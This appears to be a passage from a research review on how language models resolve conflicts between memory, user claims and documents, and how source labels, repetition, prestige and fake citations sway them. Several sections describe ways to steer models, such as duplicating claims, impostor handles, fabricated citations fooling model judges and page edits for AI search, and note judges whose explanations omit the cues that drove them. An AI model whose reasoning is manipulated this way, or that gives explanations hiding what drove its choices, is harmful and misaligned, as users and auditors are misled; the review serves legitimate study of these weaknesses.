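P is 1 if the model answered correctly without any outside claim. U and D are 1 if the prompt contains a user's or a document's claim, and U₊ and D₊ are 1 if that claim is correct. Compared with no claim, a correct user claim multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(δ_U + β_U), and a correct document claim multiplies them by e^(δ_D + β_D). For GPT-4o mini on the everyday questions, these factors were 12.1 and 18.4, while the factor for having answered correctly without a claim was 33.8. The ratio of user to document influence is 12.1/18.4, or 0.66, and memory's share of the sum of the three factors is 33.8/64.3, or 53 per cent.

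Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. The average ratio was 0.895, and individual values ran from 0.43 for Qwen3-4B in thinking mode to 1.55 for the untuned Llama 3.1 70B. Memory's share averaged 44 per cent. It was highest for GPT-4o, at 77 per cent. (The paper gives that figure for the GPT-4o family, but its own table shows about 52 per cent for GPT-4o mini.)

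The ratio is calculated from the effect of correct claims, so it doesn't directly show which source does more harm when it is wrong. In prompts with a single claim, the word "documents" made models considerably easier to mislead and slightly more open to correction. When a model's own answer was right, it kept that answer 41 per cent of the time against a wrong user but only 31 per cent of the time against wrong documents. When its own answer was wrong, it accepted a correct claim from users 87 per cent of the time and from documents 90 per cent of the time.

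These false claims were chosen to be hard to reject. When the model had answered correctly, the false claim was the wrong option it had rated most likely, and ClashEval suggests that plausible errors mislead models most easily. When the user and the documents contradicted each other, their effects on the model's confidence in the correct answer largely cancelled out on average.

The preference for documents also nearly disappeared in longer sentences. The ratio was about 0.85 on both datasets with short claims, but 0.97 and 0.99 with longer ones. Li and colleagues suggest that natural, relevant text is more persuasive and obscures the attribution. If so, the origin of a claim might matter even less in a full passage, though they didn't test this.

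Post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant, made the models favour documents more on average. The average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. But for Qwen3-8B on the mathematics problems, it rose from 0.76 to 0.97. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward deference to authoritative sources, but they did not examine the training data.

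They also fine-tuned two models on all 13 versions of the questions, always with the correct answer as the target. Qwen3-8B then kept its correct answer 67 per cent of the time when given a false claim, up from 18 per cent. But when its own answer was wrong, it accepted a correct claim only 65 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent.

### What happens inside the model

These language models pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier words to the current position. Researchers can apply the model's final word-predicting step to an earlier layer's output to see which answer the model favours there. When Fouilhé and colleagues did this, the memorised answer and the document's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the layers, in every model family they tested.

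According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2023) identified some attention heads that promote the memorised answer and others that promote the answer in the context. But Li and colleagues (2025, a different group from the one cited earlier) found that these heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, and that the effect of adjusting several heads together is not the sum of their separate effects. Adjusting a single "memory head" is therefore not a reliable way to make a model follow its documents.

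Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of a model that determines whether it answers from the context or from what it learned in training (*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*). Their prompts contain a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", a question about it, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. After fine-tuning on this task, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 with seven to nine billion parameters followed both instructions with 85 to 95 per cent accuracy.

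The researchers then took two prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied some of the model's activations from one run into the other. If this changed the answer from London to Paris, the copied layers probably encoded the choice between context and memory. In each model, they narrowed the search to one direction in the activations of a single layer. The activations' position along this direction corresponds to whether the model follows the context or its memory, so changing the position can switch the answer.

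The same direction worked in related models that had not been fine-tuned for the task, and with prompts that gave no instruction about which source to use. So the fine-tuning probably used a mechanism that already existed. The experiment doesn't explain what sets this mechanism when nobody has told the model which source to trust.

### How training changes reliance on documents

Post-training can make a model more or less likely to answer from memory rather than from a document. In the comparison by Fouilhé and colleagues, it lowered the rate of memorised answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3. It lowered the rate by 5.0 points in the Reasoning version of Ministral-3, which starts from the same base models as the Instruct version.

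One explanation is the choice of training examples. Suppose an example contains a passage about Paris, asks for the capital of France and gives "Paris" as the correct answer. A model that has already learned this fact can answer correctly without using the passage, so training on the example may strengthen its reliance on memory rather than on the passage. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), Goyal and colleagues (2024) showed that a large proportion of such examples substantially increases reliance on parametric knowledge. Examples in which the passage contradicts what the model has learned have the opposite effect, because the model can get the right answer only by using the passage.

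*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on a supplied text, and suggests that this teaches models to give such text less weight. Models trained with a special token marking those examples made more use of the supplied text when the token was present.

Longpre and colleagues had already found in 2021 that models trained with less relevant passages stuck to memorised answers more often, presumably because the passages were often no help. Adding passages with swapped names to the training data reduced the memorisation ratio from 27.1 to 1.9 per cent on new questions with familiar answers. It also improved accuracy on unaltered news questions by 4.4 points.

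Training a model to be more faithful to a document can damage its other abilities, however. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made its answers more faithful to the text but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9 per cent. The scores also fell among answers of similar length, so shorter answers do not fully explain the drop.

### Following a document and being right

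A model that always follows its documents also repeats their errors. In 2024, Google's AI search summaries included advice to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, taken from a forum joke and a satirical article. But a model that always relied on memory would miss anything that changed after its training. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final, which would still name Argentina as champions after Spain beat them.

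Which error matters more depends on how often the documents are right. Let f be the share of conflicts in which the document is right, and assume that the model's memory is right in all the others. Then

accuracy = f × (accuracy when the document is right) + (1 − f) × (accuracy when memory is right)

With the ClashEval figures, and assuming that each model's two rates stay the same as f changes, this gives:

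| Documents right in | Always follow | Always keep | GPT-4o | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of conflicts | 20% | 80% | 44% | 65% |
| 50% of conflicts | 50% | 50% | 62% | 74% |
| 90% of conflicts | 90% | 10% | 85% | 87% |

Claude Opus does best in the middle row, but always following the document would do better if documents were right in more than about 86 per cent of conflicts. Below about 32 per cent, always ignoring the document would do better. A carefully maintained medical reference could be above the upper threshold and an open web search below the lower one, so the same model might follow documents too rarely in one product and too often in the other.

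Pham Van and Tran prove a general version of this. The score of any fixed rule is a straight line in f, and a system that knows f and adjusts to it can do at least as well as every such line. It needs to combine how often documents are right in general with evidence about the case at hand:

odds that the document is right = prior odds × P(evidence | document right) / P(evidence | memory right)

Suppose, using invented figures, that when a document conflicts with a model's memory, the document is right 70 per cent of the time and the memory 30 per cent. The prior odds are then 7 to 3 in favour of the document. Suppose also that the model gives the same answer every time someone asks it without a document, and that such consistency is seven times as common when its memory is right. The odds become 7 to 21, so there is a 75 per cent chance that the memory is correct.

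The size of the disagreement between a model and a document is not enough to show which to trust. The more a document changes the model's predictions, the further a method called AdaCAD pushes the answer towards the document. Pham Van and Tran found that, with wrong contexts, the average strength of this push was 0.375 when Llama's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, so it was almost no help in deciding which source to trust. On questions that Llama could answer by itself, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 70 per cent of the wrong contexts, compared with 20 per cent for the unmodified model.

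Their system first has the model write down what it learned in training about the facts in the context. It does this six times, treats statements that recur as more reliable, and then has the model answer. With a wrong context, this raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 8.2 to 67.0 per cent on the same questions, and Llama's from 12.0 to 32.2 per cent. In many cases, therefore, the false context had kept the models from using knowledge they still had.

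The system matched or beat the best existing method at every mix of correct and incorrect contexts, but only when the researchers set its prior to the true share of correct contexts. A search service's operator would have to estimate that share, which probably differs between subjects. The system also brought no gain on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

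## Which publishers and kinds of institution do models trust?

When two claims labelled with their sources conflict, most of the models tested favour a government agency or a newspaper over a private individual or a social media account. They also favour some real outlets, journals and shops over others, often in a way that suits the subject. But repeating a claim can outweigh its source's standing, and a model may rate one source as more credible but favour the other in its answers. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies, one by Schuster and colleagues and one by Khan and colleagues. The newest models they tested date from spring 2025, and neither study included a developer's largest commercial model.

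### Government agencies, newspapers and individuals

Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional subjects. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers made 7,440 pairs by changing one entry at a time in tables about 373 people, buildings, events and other subjects. They moved exact dates by up to a year and most other numbers by up to 20 per cent, and replaced entries such as professions with plausible alternatives. Without labels, the models chose the changed entry 48.7 to 53.6 per cent of the time, so neither version was noticeably more plausible.

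Each table's source label was also invented, and might name the civil registry of a fictional town, the town's *Herald*, a person with a common American name or an account such as @GrantedMortal7505. All 13 models favoured a table with any of these labels over one marked "No source available". When both tables had a source, 11 of the 13 models favoured government and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. Each model's preferences were also transitive, so a model that favoured registries over newspapers and newspapers over private individuals also favoured registries over private individuals. A voting method that combined the 13 rankings put government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media accounts last.

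The researchers measured agreement between the models with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement:

W = 12S / [m² (n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of rankings and n is the number of items ranked. S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's rank total and the average rank total. The 13 models had a W of 0.74.

That is high, but it comes mostly from the divide between institutions and individuals. Suppose all 13 models ranked both institutions above both individuals, but split 7 to 6 over which institution came first and 7 to 6 over which individual came third. The rank totals would be 19, 20, 45 and 46, S would be 677, and W would be 0.80. So a W of 0.74 doesn't show that the models agree about government and newspapers. The better evidence for that part of the order is that the combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers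 changed the answer letters to numbers, reworded the instruction or removed its mention of sources. (Without that mention, the preference for labelled tables became weaker, and the names of individuals sometimes had no positive effect.)

The experiment's design may also partly explain why government ranked first. The researchers wrote separate agency names for each type of subject, so a person's date of birth came from a civil registry, the office that would keep the record. The newspapers and individuals had no such connection to the facts. Agencies also have little reason to misstate most of the facts used, such as a building's capacity or a person's eye colour. The experiment doesn't show whether models would favour a ministry over a newspaper on whether the ministry's own policy had succeeded.

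The preferences persist when the models aren't forced to choose. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", 11 of the 13 models produced the same order as before. Most models rarely used the new option, although it was the only justified answer when there were no labels. Without labels, its average probability ranged from 0.2 per cent in two of the OLMo models to 59.4 per cent in Qwen2.5 32B.

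### Popularity and personal details

The models also favoured popular sources over obscure ones of the same kind. They tended to prefer newspapers with a circulation of 25,000 to 600,000 over those with 100 to 5,000, and social media accounts with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. A large newspaper may have more staff to check its facts, so circulation could be weak evidence of accuracy. Follower count is poorer evidence because it mainly measures popularity and is easy to inflate.

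Personal details had much less effect. Most models slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles, as well as newspapers from the same place as the subject. In the human studies that Schuster and colleagues cite, by contrast, people found men more credible than women. When the two labels were "User" and "AI Assistant", smaller models tended to favour the assistant and larger ones the user, except in the Gemma family, where every model favoured the user.

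### Repetition against credibility

A search engine often returns several pages that make the same claim. To test what this does to source preference, Schuster and colleagues put a government table against a conflicting claim from social media and varied how often the claim appeared and how many accounts stood behind it. The shift is the average change in source preference, in percentage points, compared with one table on each side:

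| Social media side | Accounts | Average shift | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables | One | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two identical tables | Two, one per table | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table | Two, both named on it | 6.2 | Government |

This design separates the effect of the number of sources from the effect of the amount of text. A second copy from the same account added no evidence, yet it made all 13 models favour the social media claim. Attributing the copy to a different account, which does add evidence, moved the average by only another 3.9 points.

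How large should the shift be? In the earlier invented example, a civil registry was right 95 per cent of the time and an anonymous account 60 per cent, with independent errors. If one account contradicts the registry, the chance that the registry is right is 92.7 per cent. If two accounts agree against it, the chance is

0.95 × 0.40² / (0.95 × 0.40² + 0.05 × 0.60²) = 0.894

A second account should therefore lower confidence in the registry by about 3 points, and a copy of the first account's table shouldn't lower it at all. By that standard, the 6.2-point shift for two accounts named on one table is slightly too large, and the 30.0-point shift for a copy is far too large.

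Models also mostly favoured repeated tables with no source over a single table with one. The effect of repetition was strongest when none of the tables had a source, so source labels do weaken it somewhat. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original order. Fine-tuning one small model worked better.

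Deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in this experiment, which used only identical tables. On the web, dozens of articles may repeat a press release's claim in different words, and these are harder to recognise as copies. The experiment doesn't show how strongly models respond to this kind of repetition. If the effect is similar, anyone who can publish many pages could overcome a model's preference for official sources without imitating an official source.

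### Named outlets, journals and shops

Invented labels show how models treat a newspaper in general, but real outlets have reputations. Khan and colleagues tested real labels on 12 models from six developers. Ten were open-weight models with about 1 to 15 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025. The labels came from two sets of 60 news outlets, one balanced by political leaning and one by region, and from 50 journals and conferences and 70 online shops.

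The models chose between two news stories, two research papers or two product offers. A language model had written both texts in each news and research pair, so a preference for machine-written style could not favour either one. The offers in each product pair differed only in the shop.

To measure how strongly a model distinguishes between sources, Khan and colleagues take the standard deviation of the preference percentages. If every source wins half its comparisons, the value is 0. If a model ranks 60 outlets in a strict order, their preference percentages run evenly from 0 to 100 and the value is just over 29, which is the maximum. These are the results for seven of the models:

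| Model | News outlets, asked directly | News outlets, choosing stories | Journals, choosing papers | Shops, choosing products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 29.2 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 3.7 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.7 | 21.1 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.7 | 7.6 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 19.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
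| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 10.7 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

(The news columns are for the set balanced by political leaning.)

Khan and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger preferences. Across all four sets of sources, the larger of two models from the same developer had the stronger preference in 14 of 20 comparisons, assuming that GPT-4.1 Mini is larger than Nano. The exceptions included Nano, which had stronger preferences than Mini in three of the four sets, and the smaller Qwen model, which had stronger preferences among journals than the larger one.

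A value near zero may also reflect position bias. Each pair appears in both orders, so a model that always chose the first offer would give every shop a preference percentage of exactly 50. Some small models may therefore be unable to compare the shops, which is different from treating them as equals. Models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources in a similar order.

The rankings also change with the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* did well for health papers and badly for computer vision, and the American electronics chain Best Buy won 97 per cent of its comparisons for electronics but only 51 per cent for groceries. News outlets' rankings varied less, perhaps because most outlets cover every subject. Some rankings are hard to justify. *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above the main machine translation conference for papers on computational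 linguistics. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models may be responding to general prestige, or may lack information about some of the venues.

Models don't always recognise an outlet under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 per cent of the time when the label gave its name, 53 per cent when it gave the outlet's handle on X, @apfactcheck, and 51 per cent when it gave the address of that account. Giving the outlet's own web address didn't cause the same drop. Models were better at linking a handle to an outlet when the handle resembled the outlet's name. An impostor account with a name like that of a trusted outlet might therefore benefit from the outlet's reputation.

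Sellers on Amazon mostly have no such reputation, so Khan and colleagues also tested how models choose between them, using 59,375 real sets of offers. The models relied on the details in the listings but weighted them differently. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave more weight to price than the others did, and Mistral Nemo gave more weight to ratings. None of them behaved much like Amazon's Buy Box algorithm, which picks the default seller and strongly favours offers that Amazon itself sells or ships.

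### Swapping the labels on real news

Khan and colleagues tested models on real news articles, which differ in content as well as source. The articles came from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. The paper's main text gives the number of events as 3,855, but the appendix gives this as the number of articles, which would mean about a third as many events. For each event, a model saw three articles in shuffled order and chose the one it judged to best meet journalistic standards.

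The researchers ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, with the names shown and with the names swapped between articles. A model that judged only the text would make much the same choices each time, while one that judged only the outlet's name would choose whichever article carried the name it favoured.

The larger models' choices mostly followed the labels. These models chose right-leaning articles much more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, and the outlet names that helped were those that had ranked highly in the controlled tests. Khan and colleagues say the labels added to a tendency to pass over right-leaning articles, so the text appears to have influenced the choices too. The smaller models chose about equally from all three groups in every condition. Telling models not to be swayed by the source had little effect.

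Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, studied the same question for citations, using recent news articles labelled as left- or right-leaning. They found that an article's source mattered more than its content. Schuster and colleagues summarise this result as a strong influence of political bias in the selection of sources. Dai and colleagues warn that a few outlets could determine much of what AI search users see.

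*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found a similar pattern when it gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten outlets to cite. Most citations to these outlets went to the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN, and very few to the *Washington Examiner*, the *New York Post* and Fox News. The pattern was clear in ChatGPT and Claude but less so in Gemini, though 99.4 per cent of Gemini's citations were to sources outside the list, which left almost no data on its leaning. The study also didn't hold the content fixed, so it is weaker evidence of a preference than an experiment that changes only the source label.

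### Political leaning or reputation for accuracy?

A model that favoured outlets with a reputation for careful reporting, and ignored their politics, could still prefer left-leaning and centrist labels. In the controlled tests by Khan and colleagues, the centrist outlets included Reuters and BBC News, while the right-leaning ones included Breitbart News, *The Epoch Times* and the opinion pages of the *Wall Street Journal*. The prompt also asked about journalistic standards, so a model had some reason to take the outlet's record into account.

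To separate the two explanations, researchers need an independent measure of each outlet's reliability. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) tested whether nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta could tell credible outlets from unreliable ones. The models could rate most outlets, but larger models more often declined for lack of information. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compares models' ratings of 2,302 outlets with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations whose staff assess news sites on criteria such as factual accuracy and transparency.

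These ratings assess each outlet separately and don't show which article a model would choose. A cleaner test would swap labels only between left- and right-leaning outlets with equal scores for accuracy. Reputation would explain the preference if it disappeared, but if it remained, political leaning would be the more likely cause, although the outlets might still differ in fame.

### Academic prestige in newer models

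The best evidence on newer models concerns research papers. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 250 computer science questions, a model saw ten real papers and recommended the one that best addressed the question. Each entry included the title and abstract, the venue, the number of citations, and the authors with their affiliations and h-indices. (An author with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

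The researchers then swapped the venue, citation and author details between high- and low-prestige papers, left the titles and abstracts in place, and asked the models again. With a neutral instruction, the recommendation changed in 21 per cent of cases for GPT-5.4, 26 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. For the small open-weight models, it changed in 45 to 74 per cent of cases. The models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt, so some of these recommendations would probably have changed without the swap.

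However, prestige clearly helps a paper. Across all models and instructions, the top papers received 52.1 per cent of recommendations with their true details but only 32.5 per cent with the details of less prestigious papers. The top papers made up 30 per cent of the candidates, so the swap removed nearly all of their advantage. Low-prestige papers rose from 11.8 to 20.2 per cent, about their share of the candidates, but they would have overtaken the top papers if the models had followed prestige alone.

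Other results also suggest that prestige has a limited effect. After the swap, only 40.9 per cent of the changed recommendations went to a paper with a higher prestige score. In another test, Jinadu and colleagues gave papers of middling prestige inflated citation counts and h-indices, as well as elite venues and affiliations. The share of recommendations that went to these papers rose only from 20.8 to 22.8 per cent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. These two models may still have responded to the new details, because the eight models together had chosen middling papers less often than chance before the change.

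A separate pilot measured which details matter most. Venue had the largest weight (0.35 out of 1), followed by the authors' median h-index (0.29), their highest h-index (0.19), citation count (0.14) and the authors' affiliations (0.03). The pilot used only three of the small open-weight models, so the order may differ in the newer commercial ones.

### Stated and revealed preferences

A model's answers about a source's credibility can differ from its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models to name the more credible source in 15 contrasts, such as a newspaper against a private individual or an older person against a younger one. They used 20 phrasings of the question and compared the answers with the models' behaviour when two tables conflicted.

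In 139 of the 195 cases, the model's stated preference matched the direction of its behaviour but was significantly stronger. In the 38 cases where the two were opposite, the model had usually behaved differently from the other models. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B sided with younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts, but named older people as more credible. As a result, the models agreed more in their stated preferences (Kendall's W = 0.77) than in their behaviour (0.59), so a questionnaire would make them appear more alike than they are in use.

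Khan and colleagues found a similar exaggeration. When asked directly, most of their models ranked the 60 outlets in an almost strict order, with values close to the maximum of 29. The same labels had a weaker effect when the models chose between stories. The direction could also change, as with GPT-4.1 Mini, which favoured news sources with fewer followers on X when asked directly but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing stories.

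A model's explanation of a particular choice is not a reliable guide either. Jinadu and colleagues found that, with the neutral instruction, 31.6 per cent of explanations mentioned a sign of prestige, while 44.2 per cent of recommendations changed when the prestige details were swapped. The figures measure different things, but an auditor who read only the explanations would probably underestimate the effect of prestige.

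### When is such trust warranted?

A source label deserves the most weight when the content gives no other reason to choose. In the experiment with conflicting tables, both entries were equally plausible and the model had no way to check them, so following the civil registry was sensible. Khan and colleagues also note that a preference for certain outlets could help users find high-quality sources, though it could also keep them from discovering others.

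When the model can read the text, the label should matter less, but it can still matter. You can't tell from an abstract whether the data are sound, or from a news article whether the reporter checked the quotations. Sound data are more likely in a demanding journal, and checked quotations in a careful newspaper. The user's request matters too. Jinadu and colleagues count a changed recommendation as bias because their prompt asked for the paper that best addressed the question. They wouldn't if the user had asked for highly cited work.

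A preference for institutions is harder to defend when the institution has an interest in the answer or an individual has better access to the facts. A resident may know before the council does that a flood has reached her street. Schuster and colleagues hold that trust in institutions is generally good, but that institutions often reproduce inequalities of race and gender, so people from marginalised groups can be more credible than the official account of their situation. A model that always ranked individuals last would tend to miss such testimony.

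Trust in a label is only justified if the label is genuine. In all of the swap experiments, the models' choices shifted towards names that the researchers had attached to someone else's text. A search service can reduce the risk of false labels by taking the label from the page's web address, since a name in the text itself is much easier to fake.

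## Which signs of authority in the text itself sway a model?

Of the authority cues in a text, references have the strongest evidence of swaying models. Models that judge which of two answers is better often favour the one with references, even when the references are made up. But when models had to answer a question from two conflicting web pages, adding references to a page did not help it. The page's relevance to the question mattered much more. Confident wording and neat formatting rarely mislead recent judge models. Models accept false medical advice far more often in hospital notes than in Reddit posts, although the format of the notes may not be the reason.

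An authority cue is a feature of a text that suggests expertise or official standing. In the Leeds example, the forum poster could cite an invented housing survey, write like an economist or format the post as an official bulletin, all without changing the rent figure or naming a real publisher.

### Relevance against references

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested such cues on real web pages. GPT-4 wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, such as "is aspartame linked to cancer", and the researchers used Google to find pages on both sides. They took the most relevant 512-token passage from each page and left out the page's web address. For Llama 2, this produced 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

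The model then saw one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and had to answer using only those two texts. A passage's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model's answer agreed with it. For example, if a "yes" passage is paired with six "no" passages and each pair is shown in both orders, there are 12 trials. If the model answers "yes" in 9 of them, the passage's win rate is 75 per cent.

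To find out what causes a passage to win, Wan and colleagues edited the "yes" passages and measured the change in win rate. Claude Instant, a small model from Anthropic, made most of the edits. Some imitated features that people find credible:

- references to scientific sources
- a more confident, technical or objective style
- extra information on the general topic
- a fake author's name and telephone number

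Other edits made the passage more relevant to the question. The simplest began the passage with "The following text is about the question:" followed by the question. Any edit might change the win rate a little, so the researchers compared each one with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

The credibility edits either had no effect on the win rate or lowered it compared with the control, while the relevance edits raised it substantially. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in a chart. In the unedited passages too, similarity between passage and question, as measured by a dense retriever, correlated strongly with the win rate in four of the five models. The exception was GPT-4, for which the analysis had only 38 passages, compared with 242 to 334 for the others.

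Two of the relevance edits also made a passage's position easier to find, which would help it even with a careful reader. One added a sentence that stated the answer, and the other used Claude Instant to emphasise the sentences that answered the question. Adding a line that only repeats the question is a better test of relevance alone, and it also worked.

The credibility edits also had side effects. In the paper's example of an objective rewrite, the claim that a landline was "probably more secure than a cell phone" became the claim that it "may offer more secure communication", and the text became much shorter. Weakening the claim could lower the win rate even if an objective tone by itself raised it.

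All five models date from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. More recent evidence on references comes from other tasks.

### Made-up references in judging

When a language model acts as a judge, made-up references can change its verdict. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) credit Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024) with showing that such references could disrupt judges' accuracy. Ye and Wang's team had judges compare two answers, then added a fake citation to one and asked again. They also repeated the comparison with nothing changed, because a judge may not give the same verdict twice.

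| Judge | Same verdict after fake citation | Same verdict on plain repeat | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.2% | 90.6% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 92.5% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 77.9% | 90.4% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 79.6% | 88.4% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 86.5% | 91.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.6% | 85.6% | 1.0 |

The last column is a rough estimate of the citation's effect. The citation test used only 150 pairs, so the differences for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo could be due to chance. The measure counts changes in either direction, but in the paper's case studies judges gave the citations as a reason for their choice. Fake quotations and book references changed more verdicts than fake web addresses did.

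In *The Silent Judge* (2025), "expert" labels influenced model judges' verdicts, but the judges' explanations never mentioned the labels. The explanations referred instead to qualities such as clarity and completeness.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested newer judges on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. In the citation test, the incorrect answer gained fabricated studies, institutions and scholarly jargon, while the correct one stayed plain. In the confidence test, the incorrect answer was assertive and the correct one hesitant. In the formatting test, the incorrect answer had headings and typeset equations and the correct one was plain text. Each test had 500 pairs, and the table shows how often the judge chose the correct answer:

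| Judge | Fake citations | Fake citations, with a warning | Confident wording | Professional formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

The paper doesn't report accuracy for the same pairs without the cues, so the first column alone doesn't show how many errors the citations caused. But the citation and confidence tests both drew their questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, and judges were 20 to 42 points less accurate in the citation test. Difficult questions are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the lower accuracy. The jargon may have contributed, since it always appeared with the citations.

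All three judge models did better when warned about authority cues in advance. This doesn't prove that they became better at weighing evidence, because the citations always appeared in the incorrect answer, so a judge that distrusted every citation would have had a perfect score. A fairer test would also include correct answers with genuine references.

### Why references help in one task and not the other

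Judging quality is a different task from answering a question. A person who asks which of two answers is better may reasonably want one that names its sources, and a judge that can't look up a reference has to take it at face value. The models in Wan and colleagues' experiment only had to answer yes or no based on two texts, which they could do by finding the passage that addressed the question most directly, without considering how well either text supported its claims.

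The results for Claude Opus 4.6 give some support to this explanation. Yin and colleagues asked it to re-examine its verdicts for bias. It typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still considered the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Re-examination corrected only 28 of its 106 errors in the citation test, while the advance warning corrected 62. Some of the errors may therefore come from how the model understands the task rather than from belief in the citation.

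The texts also differ. The web passages averaged 365 words and often already mentioned studies or quoted experts, so one more reference changed little. In a short answer, an invented study can be the only evidence on either side. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model the same pair of texts twice, once asking which is better and once asking for the answer to the question.

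### Can a citation make a claim less believable?

A citation can also make models reject a claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached real and fabricated citations to about 110,000 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each citation gave an author, a publication and a year. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and used another model to judge whether each response was factually wrong.

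Fabricated citations made Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 less likely to accept both true and false claims. Their error rates rose by 22.3, 19.6 and 15.0 points respectively on true claims, but fell on false ones. Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as a failure "under authority pressure". But simple deference to citations would have led the models to accept more claims of both kinds, so the two results together look more like suspicion.

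This suspicion is partly justified. A sentence that begins "According to" and names a study that doesn't exist is partly false, even if the fact it reports is true. Half of the pairings crossed subject areas, so even the real citations often had nothing to do with the claim. This may be why real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models.

In Phi-4 Mini and two Gemma models, by contrast, fabricated citations increased errors on both true and false claims. The paper reports that every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations, but its tables contradict this. Gemma 3 4B, for example, was wrong on 24 per cent of those claims and on 42 per cent of false claims without a citation.

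The publication's prestige made almost no difference to error rates, although journal prestige does affect which papers models recommend. Error rates varied by only 0.5 to 3.7 points across four levels of prestige, in no consistent order. The position of the citation mattered more. Putting "According to" and the source before the claim was one of the two most harmful formats in five of the seven models, while giving only an author and year was the least harmful in six.

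### Do references make AI search feature a page more?

Website owners have a commercial interest in these cues. Editing pages so that AI search features them more is called generative engine optimisation (GEO), after *GEO* by Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023). Three of the edits in that paper add signs of evidence. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes them as adding citations from credible sources, adding quotations from such sources, and replacing general discussion with statistics.

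Aggarwal and colleagues measured how many of an answer's words came from a page, giving more weight to words near the beginning of the answer. On Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, adding quotations to the page raised this measure by 22 per cent. Adding citations or statistics raised it by up to 9 per cent, and raised a second, more subjective measure by up to 37 per cent. Stuffing the page with keywords from the query did poorly, although a similar edit had helped in Wan and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments measured different outcomes, and a page can determine whether an answer is yes or no without supplying much of the answer's text.

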